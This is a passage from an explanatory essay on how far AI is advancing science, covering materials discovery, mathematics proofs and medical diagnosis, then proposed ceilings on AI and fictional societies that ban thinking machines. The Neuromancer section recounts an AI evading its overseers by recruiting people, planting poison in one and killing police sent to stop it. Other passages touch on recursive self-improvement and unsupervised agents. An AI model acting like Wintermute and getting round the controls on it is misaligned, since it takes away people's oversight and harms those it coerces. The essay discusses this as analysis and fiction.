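The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was meant to make such predicted materials in powder form. It chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals and their calculated properties, and checked them against DeepMind's data. AI models suggested recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the ingredients, heated them and X-rayed the product. If a recipe gave too little of the target, another program proposed a better one. In 2023 the team reported making 41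 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues rechecked the X-ray data for all 43 claimed compounds, including two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which elements shared positions, which the A-Lab had reported as ordered versions. For others, a mixture of known substances explained the X-ray pattern better. The software had checked for signs of its target without properly testing whether known substances could produce the same pattern.

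The A-Lab team published an *Author Correction* in January 2026. They had used "new" to mean new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, and reviewers checked the reanalysis.

The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), counts partly disordered versions of a target material as successes. Leeman's team does not, which explains much of the remaining disagreement. The robots appear to have made roughly the intended material in most cases. This is an achievement in automation but weak evidence that AI can discover new materials.

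### What later laboratories have made

Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties, had a similar problem. To demonstrate it, its developers chose a proposed compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which a laboratory made in disordered form. Other chemists had already made that form in 1971, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026).

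Di Gianluca and colleagues, physicists at the University of Florida, tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. GNoME's list was not among the three. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, then heated some of the samples at 1,000°C for a week. Eight formed an ordered crystal with the right composition, though two of these had a different structure from the one predicted to be most stable. Three of the eight were already known, and the physicists count only three as entirely new. All three new compounds contain platinum, which is expensive, so a manufacturer would need a very good reason to use them.

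They also review earlier tests, which had very different results.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The definitions of success differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Gautier's team did best by staying within one family of compounds that chemists understood well and choosing candidates with a large energy margin. Di Gianluca's team found a similar pattern among its 34 targets. Eleven passed a second test of the structure's stability, had a negative energy margin in one of the databases (meaning predicted stability) and were unlikely to be disordered. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23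 did. These filters would be very valuable if they worked as well on new targets, but the team identified them from the same 34 results.

### Fast and cheap feedback

Meteorologists can check every forecast within days. ECMWF starts a new AIFS forecast every six hours, and satellites and weather stations then measure what happens. Meteorologists collect these observations anyway, so an extra test takes little extra work. If an upgrade makes Arctic forecasts worse, developers find out quickly and can look for the cause. AlphaFold's developers also had a clear target and a regular contest, although they had to wait months for its results.

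Once a material has been proposed, somebody has to make it, establish what it is, and find a use for it, all of which take longer than proposing it. The A-Lab tried 57 targets in 17 days, and at that rate it would need more than 300 years to try every crystal on GNoME's list once. Identifying a material can take longer than making it, and the argument over the A-Lab's powders lasted two years. For a battery material, engineers would then have to test how well it conducts ions and whether it survives repeated charging, and a factory would have to make it cheaply.

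GNoME did get fast feedback, but from quantum-mechanical calculations rather than from attempts to make the crystals. The calculations leave out heat and disorder, so the network could keep improving its score while proposing crystals that nobody can make. The results also vary between databases. Of the 31 Florida targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another. The reanalysis data for weather models also come partly from physical calculations, but observations continually correct those calculations.

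Faster laboratories would help, and so would publishing failed syntheses, which Di Gianluca and colleagues recommend. General-purpose models can help too. The Florida team used Claude to write analysis code, fit X-ray patterns and search the literature, while the physicists directed each task and made the final decisions. They learned only from a later, more thorough search that three of their eight successes were already known. A better search at the start would have spared them making those three, but it couldn't have shown which of the remaining 31 would form.

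## Mathematics and diagnosis, where general models overtook specialised ones

The Florida physicists used Claude only as an assistant, but in mathematics general-purpose models now do much of the central work, and some of their proofs settle questions that people had failed to answer for decades. These models have overtaken the specialised systems that were still the strongest at hard mathematics in 2024, even though AlphaFold had made it reasonable to expect specialised systems to stay ahead. This reversal is probably the best scientific evidence against relying on narrow AI.

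### The Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems. Together they solved four and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. To prove that *n*² + *n* is always even, for example, it might rewrite the expression as *n*(*n* + 1) and then treat even and odd values of *n* separately. DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then practised on them by trial and error and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it also practised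 on variations of each problem, and some solutions took up to three days.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a conventional program, which uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from a diagram, with a language model that suggests extra points and lines when the rules aren't enough. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the language model might add the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. The rules can then show that the two halves match. The combined system solved 42 of 50 Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, a figure also given in Greenbot's *AI reaches human-level math reasoning at IMO 2025* (2025).

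People had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language for both programs. Neither could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for gold. According to Greenbot, it kept to the contest's time limits, had no internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It was a general-purpose language model with no component specialised for geometry. Gemini Deep Think, a general model from Google DeepMind, got the same score from the Olympiad's official markers, while OpenAI had relied on former medallists to grade its model's proofs.

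The problems change every year, so the two years' scores aren't strictly comparable. Specialised systems had improved too, and Aristotle, which Harmonic built to prove theorems in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. So general models had only caught up at the Olympiad, though they were far faster than AlphaProof and didn't need the problems translated for them. General models have since produced most of the famous AI results in research mathematics.

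### Research problems and what has been checked

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model, scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

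In between, Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to a corrected set of 43 problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, because if Tier 4 had the same error rate, a perfect model would still have scored at least 58% on the old version. A stronger objection is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. A model can also give the right final answer without a valid proof.

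On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing full proofs by an unreleased model. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

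Many of the manuscripts come with a Lean proof, and OpenAI concedes that the others may contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI also told reporters that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers this claim unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

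Number theorists have looked closely at one of the boldest claims, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it returns zero), apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. One OpenAI manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and a second proves a weaker limit of 11/12.

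kwnorton (2026) reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose techniques contributed to the proof, believes the second manuscript is correct. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn calls the proof a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Mathematicians had expected a proof to require new concepts.

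A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours writing a Lean version, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

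The Lean version did not match the 166-page paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that in one place the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. They use a simpler example to show how this can happen. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a translation into Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

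So the Lean code supports OpenAI's theorem but doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Hansen himself thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI also says it has solved part of a third Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, but is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it.

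OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof adds an external force designed to make the flow break down. The official problem statement allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without a force, as Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof that needs no force. Soon afterwards, nobody outside their team had checked it, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate it depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

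On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Volunteers checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. The volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, so an error would go undetected only if all of them missed it.

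The Clay Institute hasn't accepted the proof. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But there seems to be little doubt about the result, and mathematicians are now trying to understand the proof. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Anthropic researchers and Claude had cut it to 76,000 lines five days after its release, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps.

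### Whether the success will spread

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that, before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The article suggests that the kind of intelligence involved may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that progress on problems whose answers computers can grade doesn't carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments (Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026)).

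Mathematics offers even faster feedback than weather forecasting, since Lean can reject a faulty step immediately and with very little computation. The results are therefore strong evidence that general models can overtake specialised ones where trial and error is quick and easy, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in medicine.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's more worrying view that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. If Yudkowsky is right, the models that could help science most are also the most likely to drive recursive self-improvement.

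### A panel of doctors made from one model

Diagnosis is a harder test than mathematics because patients' records are incomplete and medical tests cost money. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player sees a short description of a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for, and a second model compares the player's diagnosis with the published one.

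Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, instructs a general-purpose language model, rather than a medical one, to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses the tests that best distinguish them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the work for mistakes. They then agree on the next step.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the five roles, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

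| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO at its most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The general model, o3, provided nearly all the accuracy, scoring 79% without the panel. At the standard setting, the panel mainly cut the cost, by about 70%. It helped weaker models more.

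The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists from the United States and Britain, and the researchers didn't let them consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. A family doctor would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The journal also picks cases because they are rare or puzzling, so the 20% doesn't show how often doctors are right in ordinary practice. None of the patients was healthy, so the test couldn't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

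A general model had already outscored a specialised one on medical knowledge. In 2023, Nori and other Microsoft researchers used carefully designed prompts to get GPT-4 to score 90.2% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. But Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general language model with extra medical training, so the comparison was between a less specialised model and a more specialised one.

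For reading images, narrow AI has much better evidence from real patients. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with a specialised program. Radiologists who used the program found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. MAI-DxO has no comparable evidence, so a hospital choosing between the two today would have far better grounds for buying the specialised program.

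### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-author of the MAI-DxO paper, wants more systems of this kind. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from November 2025, he rejects the race to build an unlimited, highly autonomous AI, and doubts that anyone could keep control of a system designed to surpass human intelligence and keep improving. He would instead build very advanced systems for particular problems, limit their autonomy, and keep people in charge. One of his main examples is "medical superintelligence".

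MAI-DxO is an example of what Suleyman has in mind. It is built only for medical diagnosis, and a doctor could decide whether to follow its advice. A much better version might diagnose every disease more accurately than any specialist, but it would still not be superintelligence in the usual sense, because its skill would be limited to medicine. Suleyman's programme is therefore closer to what supporters of a ceiling want than its name suggests.

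The disagreement is about who sets the limits. Suleyman proposes no ban, so Microsoft would decide for itself how much autonomy is too much. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models MAI-DxO used. OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence without Suleyman's restrictions. His essay promises everyone an AI companion to help them learn and work. Such a companion would need very broad abilities, so limiting it to one domain makes much less sense than limiting a medical adviser.

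### A disputed discovery in biology

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions, and new ones can be useful in medicine and industry.

A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, Claude may have contributed a useful step to a discovery that was already well advanced. That would be poor evidence that a general model can find new biology without building on years of human work.

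A full record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added would settle much of this. Narrow tools cause less confusion about who did what. When Pauli's team used AlphaFold to study fertilisation, it was clear which part of the work was the biologists' own.

### Narrow by construction and narrow by use

AlphaGeometry 2 can only do geometry, because that is what its developers built and trained it to do. MAI-DxO is narrow only because of how Microsoft uses the model underneath. If Microsoft deleted the instructions about the five doctors, that model could write software or plan an advertising campaign.

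Most proposed ceilings would treat the two kinds differently, though not always in the way their supporters might expect.

| | AlphaGeometry 2 | MAI-DxO with o3 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps it narrow | Its construction | Its instructions | Only the problem OpenAI set |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the model outperforms everyone at nearly everything |
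| Aguirre's rules | Tier 1 | Tier 2, with a safety case before release | Probably tier 3, or prohibited if the model exceeded the training cap |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Probably too small to be covered | Could apparently continue, but nobody could fine-tune o3 | No further training and no release |

Aguirre's cap on speed probably wouldn't have stopped the agents. They produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) in 88 hours, or roughly 410,000 a second. If each token took two trillion operations, a reasonable guess for a very large model, writing them used less than 10¹⁸ operations per second, under a hundredth of his cap. Reading one another's messages would have raised the total, but perhaps not a hundredfold. His cap on training is the more serious obstacle, though OpenAI hasn't published the figure that would show whether the model exceeded it.

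A government that permits systems that are narrow by use has to permit the general model first. It then depends on whoever controls the model to keep the restrictions in place. Checking that they do is fairly easy when a company runs the model on its own computers, and nearly impossible once anyone can download it. Developers can make some limits harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering texts relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data made the model resistant to extensive attempts to teach it the missing material. But it could still use such information when somebody included it in a prompt.

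Supporters of narrow AI can answer that general models often need specialised tools. Alpöge's proof is credible because it was accepted by Lean, which only checks logic. A general model working on a new drug can use AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure. On this view, the general model mostly coordinates, and a fairly modest one might achieve a lot with excellent tools. This is plausible for drug research, but it fits the mathematics badly, because general models had to find much of the argument before Lean could check it.

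People may also direct both kinds of system. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler problem that he already understood. He says that Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes writes that the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have required Alpöge's expertise.

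OpenAI's agents had much less supervision. They exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes in less than four days, and a person reading one every ten seconds without sleeping would need over ten months to read them all. OpenAI could choose the problem and check the result, but nobody could follow the work in between. This may not matter much for a theorem, because a wrong proof fails the check and harms nobody. Agents running laboratory experiments with as little supervision could do damage before anyone noticed.

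How much a ceiling would have held back science so far depends on its height. The Statement's threshold would probably have allowed all these results. If governments had frozen general models at their July 2025 level, when the best one solved about 5% of Tier 4, they would probably have prevented most of the mathematical results, but they would not have prevented MAI-DxO, which used models already on sale.

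## Fictional worlds that forbid thinking machines

For more than 150 years, novelists have described societies that put a ceiling on AI, though nobody has yet lived in one. They faced some of the same questions as Aguirre and Sanders, such as where to set the ceiling and who would enforce it. They also had to show people living under it, which few of the real proposals do.

### Butler and the museum of broken machines

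In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin, wrote it under the name Cellarius. He argued that machines were evolving like a new kingdom of life, with customers' choices acting as natural selection. If people came to prefer watches to clocks, for instance, clocks would go extinct.

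Butler expected machines to overtake people without any rebellion. Because the machines would need humans to feed, repair and build them, they would probably treat humans about as well as humans treat horses and dogs. He ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that anyone who called this impossible would prove that human servitude had already begun.

He reworked the letter into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). An English traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country where people live much as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. A magistrate discovers his watch, looks at it with hatred, and shows him a museum full of broken steam engines and clocks. The traveller has to leave the watch there and goes to prison. Erewhon's courts punish illness as a crime, and he gathers from his language teacher that owning a watch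 is almost as bad as having typhus.

About 500 years earlier, a scholar had persuaded the country to destroy its machines. He pointed out that machines had changed far more in a thousand years than animals had, so their lack of consciousness was no guarantee that they would never develop it. Butler's scholar added that nobody could safely put much trust in a machine's moral sense. He admitted that destroying the machines would cause suffering, because the population had grown by relying on steam, and giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the population without any more food.

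He also reports that many people are content to let machines supersede them. They expect most of mankind to accept any arrangement that brings cheaper food and clothing, and they think the change will be too gradual for anyone to fight, much like the process some AI researchers now call gradual disempowerment. The scholar has no real answer to them. He says only that the idea horrifies him as much as the idea of having nonhuman ancestors, which Butler, an admirer of Darwin, knew humans had.

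In the last of the three chapters, *The Machines*, another Erewhonian replies that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that 500 people can share. On this view a machine can't be a rival to humanity because it is part of whoever uses it. The Erewhonian cheerfully accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a banker who can order a special train has more limbs than a poor man and is therefore a more highly developed creature. The argument works well for spades and trains, which do nothing until somebody moves them, but it is much weaker for a system that makes its own plans. Karnofsky and Branwen's disagreement about tools and agents starts from roughly this distinction.

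The first scholar won. He had asked for the destruction of all the improvements of the last 300 years and would have preferred 500, but the parties settled on 271. They had argued for several years about a mangle, a laundry machine that washerwomen liked, and the final limit was just long enough to require its destruction. A date is easy to check but has little to do with danger. The same is true of a legal threshold based on the number of training operations.

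Civil war followed and killed about half the population. The anti-machinists used every known improvement in weaponry and invented some new ones, then burned the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics. Three centuries later, scholars had recovered enough fragments to work out what most of the machines had done, but by then nobody wanted to use them.

That lack of interest ends in the sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (1901), where the king forces the professors to accept the repeal of the machinery laws as part of a bargain over a new state religion. He expects machines to bring in more revenue, and the queen wants a watch. When the traveller returns after 20 years, the country has an iron and steel works. The people in power had other concerns, and nobody seems to have refuted the old case against machines.

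Butler probably didn't mean readers to find that case sound. In the preface to his second edition, he denied mocking Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He would not name the book he was aiming at, but scholars usually take it to be Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*.

### Herbert's empire without computers

Frank Herbert took the idea of a ban more seriously in *Dune* (1965), which is set more than 10,000 years after a crusade destroyed the computers and conscious robots of a civilisation spread over many planets. Herbert called the crusade the Butlerian Jihad, and according to his glossary it lasted 93 years. Its chief commandment, which RealClearBooks (2023) quotes, is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind". Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* repeats the common belief that Butler's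 letter inspired the Jihad.

In the first chapter of *Dune*, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a secretive order of women with extraordinary mental and physical training, explains to the young nobleman Paul Atreides why thinking machines are banned. People once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, she says, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II adds that the rebels were fighting a "machine-attitude" as much as the machines. He worries about how much people do without thinking.

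Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson told a different story in their prequels, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). A computer mind called Omnius rules many of humanity's planets, and the revolt spreads after a robot kills Serena Butler's small son. Omnius took power after one of the human tyrants who had used machines to conquer left too much of the work to it, so Frank Herbert's idea remains part of the backstory. Metavert's *Dune & the Butlerian Jihad* observes that Frank Herbert began his story after the war and explored its consequences.

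The two causes call for different policies. Reliable control would remove the danger of a machine that takes over, but it may increase the danger from an owner with a powerful machine, because the machine will obey every order. People who would renounce even a perfectly obedient superintelligence are closer to Frank Herbert's concern about owners than to the prequels' concern about machines taking over.

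In place of computers, the noble houses employ mentats, people trained to absorb huge quantities of information and calculate from it. Thufir Hawat, who serves Paul's father, is one of the best. Enemy agents plant evidence that Paul's mother is a traitor, and Hawat reasons carefully from it to the wrong conclusion. He doesn't suspect the real traitor, the family doctor, because everyone believes the doctor's training makes betrayal impossible.

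A mentat is also only one person. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson estimated in 1922 that keeping pace with the world's weather would take 64,000 human calculators. Herbert never explains how whole planets function with so little calculation.

Travel between the stars depends on the Spacing Guild, whose navigators take a drug called spice to foresee a safe course. Spice comes only from the desert planet Arrakis, so the empire now depends on one planet instead of on computers. Paul eventually wins the throne by threatening to destroy the supply.

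The Bene Gesserit have spent generations arranging matches to breed a man with superhuman mental powers. Herbert told Willis McNelly, a literature professor who interviewed him in 1969, that they wanted a user of power they could control. The commandment against imitating the human mind in a machine doesn't stop people from breeding, drugging and training human minds for use as equipment.

Ordinary people in *Dune* live under an emperor and hereditary lords, with little chance of changing their social position. The Reverend Mother complains of "a feudal trade culture which turns its back on most science". Herbert doesn't explain how a ban on computers would lead to feudalism. His body shields, which stop a bullet but let a slow knife through, would bring back swordsmen and duels with or without computers.

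Frank Herbert describes no inspectors enforcing the ban. After so many centuries, people seem to obey it mainly out of religious revulsion. *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), by Brian Herbert and Anderson, depicts an earlier, rougher period, some 80 years after the war. Mobs smash technology unrelated to thinking machines, while the head of the mentat school secretly keeps the mind of the robot that raised him.

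The planet Ix escaped the worst of the Jihad and sells machines that come close to breaking the commandment, or do break it. Its customers include the people who ought to enforce the law, such as Leto II, who holds nearly absolute power for about 3,500 years and uses a forbidden Ixian device to record his thoughts. Leto recalls that the Ixians once considered building a self-improving weapon that would hunt down living things, so 10,000 years of prohibition have not removed the danger of recursive self-improvement. In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), set about 1,500 years after his death, Ixian navigation machines have ended the Guild's monopoly.

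Herbert meant the empire as a comment on his own time, not as a plan. "I'm writing about the current scene, the metaphors are there," he says in The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Waldenbooks Tape Interview (with David Lynch)*. He told McNelly that the basic mistake of Western man was to assume that enough force will solve any problem, and a holy war against machines fits that description fairly well. Tim O'Reilly, in his study of Herbert, reads *Dune* as a reply to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy, in which a science of prediction guides history towards a planned result. On this reading, Herbert thought that nobody can manage the universe and that surprises are the only certainty. If he was right, it is doubtful that a permanent ban on thinking machines would hold, or that a machine could run everything.

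### Gibson's Turing police

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), companies openly own powerful AI systems, and one system, Wintermute, has limited Swiss citizenship. The law only forbids these systems from making themselves more intelligent. An international force called the Turing police watches them and will wipe any that tries to do so. One character says every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". This ban is close to Casar's stated target, and it would still allow a great deal of useful AI.

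The evasion begins with Marie-France Tessier, whose rich family owns Wintermute and a second system called Neuromancer. She wanted the two to work together, so she gave Wintermute a drive to merge with Neuromancer. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it hires people to do it, including a burnt-out hacker called Case. To make sure he cooperates, its agents have surgeons put sacs of slow poison in his blood vessels. Three Turing officers arrest Case, but Wintermute kills them with machines it controls remotely, and the merger goes ahead.

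In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the police have treaties, guns and a way to destroy the hardware, but they still lose because Wintermute has money and can recruit people by offering them what they need. Controls on chips, such as those Aguirre proposes, would have the same weakness if a system could bribe or blackmail the people who operate them.

Hardly anything changes after the merger. The merged system tells Case that things are still just things, and it has found another of its kind near a distant star. Readers can't tell from this whether the police were right to be afraid, and Gibson was not trying to settle the matter. He told the critic Larry McCaffery in the 1980s that the computers in his books were, at the most basic level, a metaphor for human memory.

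### Star Trek's servant computers and banned androids

*Star Trek* is the most cheerful of these worlds and the closest to what supporters of tool AI hope for. By the twenty-fourth century, people on Earth have abolished poverty and no longer use money. The crew of the *Enterprise* talk to a computer that can search all recorded knowledge, diagnose a fault or plot a course. The computer apparently has no goals of its own, and officers still argue about what to do and give the orders.

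No law in the early series explains this restraint. The closest thing to an explanation is "The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode in which Starfleet lets an experimental machine command the ship during a war game. The machine attacks the other ships with full-strength weapons and kills hundreds of people. Spock calls computers "excellent and efficient servants" but doesn't want to serve under them.

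*Star Trek: The Next Generation* shows how small the difference between a tool and an agent can be. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), an engineer asks the ship's computer to invent an opponent for a detective game who could defeat Data, the android officer. The computer produces a conscious Professor Moriarty, who soon takes control of part of the ship. The engineer had asked only for an opponent good enough for Data, but such an opponent had to be an agent with aims of its own. Armstrong made a similar argument about tools that recommend becoming agents.

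The Federation's prosperity in *Star Trek* is poor evidence that narrow AI makes a society prosperous, because much of it comes from replicators, which turn energy into food and most other goods. Manu Saadia argues in *Trekonomics* (2016) that politics matters too, since the Federation chose to treat the replicator as a public good. A society with replicators and no AI might be just as comfortable.

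In *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), the Federation outlaws synthetic beings after android workers on Mars destroy the shipyards and kill more than 92,000 people in 2385. It keeps its ships' computers and holographic assistants, some of which seem at least as capable as the workers were, so the law is based more on which kind of machine carried out the attack than on how much risk each kind poses. The scientist Bruce Maddox leaves for a remote planet and helps to build far more lifelike androids there.

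Viewers later learn that the Zhat Vash, a secret society of Romulans (a rival people) who dread artificial life, had sabotaged the workers to provoke the ban. The Federation lifts it after 14 years. A government that passes laws after an AI disaster might also misread the cause, especially if someone has a reason to mislead it.

One scene gives more weight to the harm a ban can do than any other work discussed here. Two of Picard's old friends have lost their young son to a rare disease. Doctors could have cured him by growing his cells in an active positronic matrix, the technology behind android brains, but none was available because of the ban. The legislators had androids in mind, but they also took away a medical treatment. Critics of Sanders and Casar's pause make a similar point about scientific uses of large models. The scene illustrates their worry well, though it isn't evidence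 of how common such cases would be.

### Yudkowsky's secret delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky invented dath ilan, a world in which people see the danger in time. He introduced it in a 2014 April Fools' Day post, in which he claimed to come from there, and later developed it in *planecrash*, a very long story he wrote online with a co-author. Dath ilan is a version of Earth with much better institutions. Its people use prediction markets to choose policies, teach children to reason about probability, and coordinate so well that they rarely get stuck in arrangements nobody wants.

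In one fictional world, earlier generations realised that advanced AI could kill everyone, so they slowed computer development and moved the dangerous research into a secret project. They also sealed the records of their own history so that nobody could use them to work out the secret. The secret is guarded by the Keepers, an order whose members train to handle dangerous knowledge. Most citizens know that something is hidden from them and trust that there is a good reason.

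The project aims to learn how to build a superintelligence safely, so dath ilan has chosen to delay building one. Yudkowsky also makes the delay less harmful than it would be on the real Earth. Nearly everyone who dies in dath ilan is cryonically preserved, in the hope that later generations can revive them. If that works, people who die before the research is finished will lose some time but live again. On Earth, almost nobody is frozen, so the harm from waiting is much harder to dismiss.

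If the danger is kept secret, citizens can't vote on it, and outsiders can't tell whether the Keepers have judged it correctly. In the real world, it is far too late to hide the idea of AI, and supporters of a ceiling mostly want an open public decision.

Yudkowsky has described dath ilan as roughly what Earth would be like if he were the average person. So its people tend to share his view of the risk and his taste for formal reasoning, and few would defect for money or fame. By choosing this population, he has removed the main obstacle to coordination.

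### What an invented society can test

The five bans stop different things, and their authors imagine very different prices.

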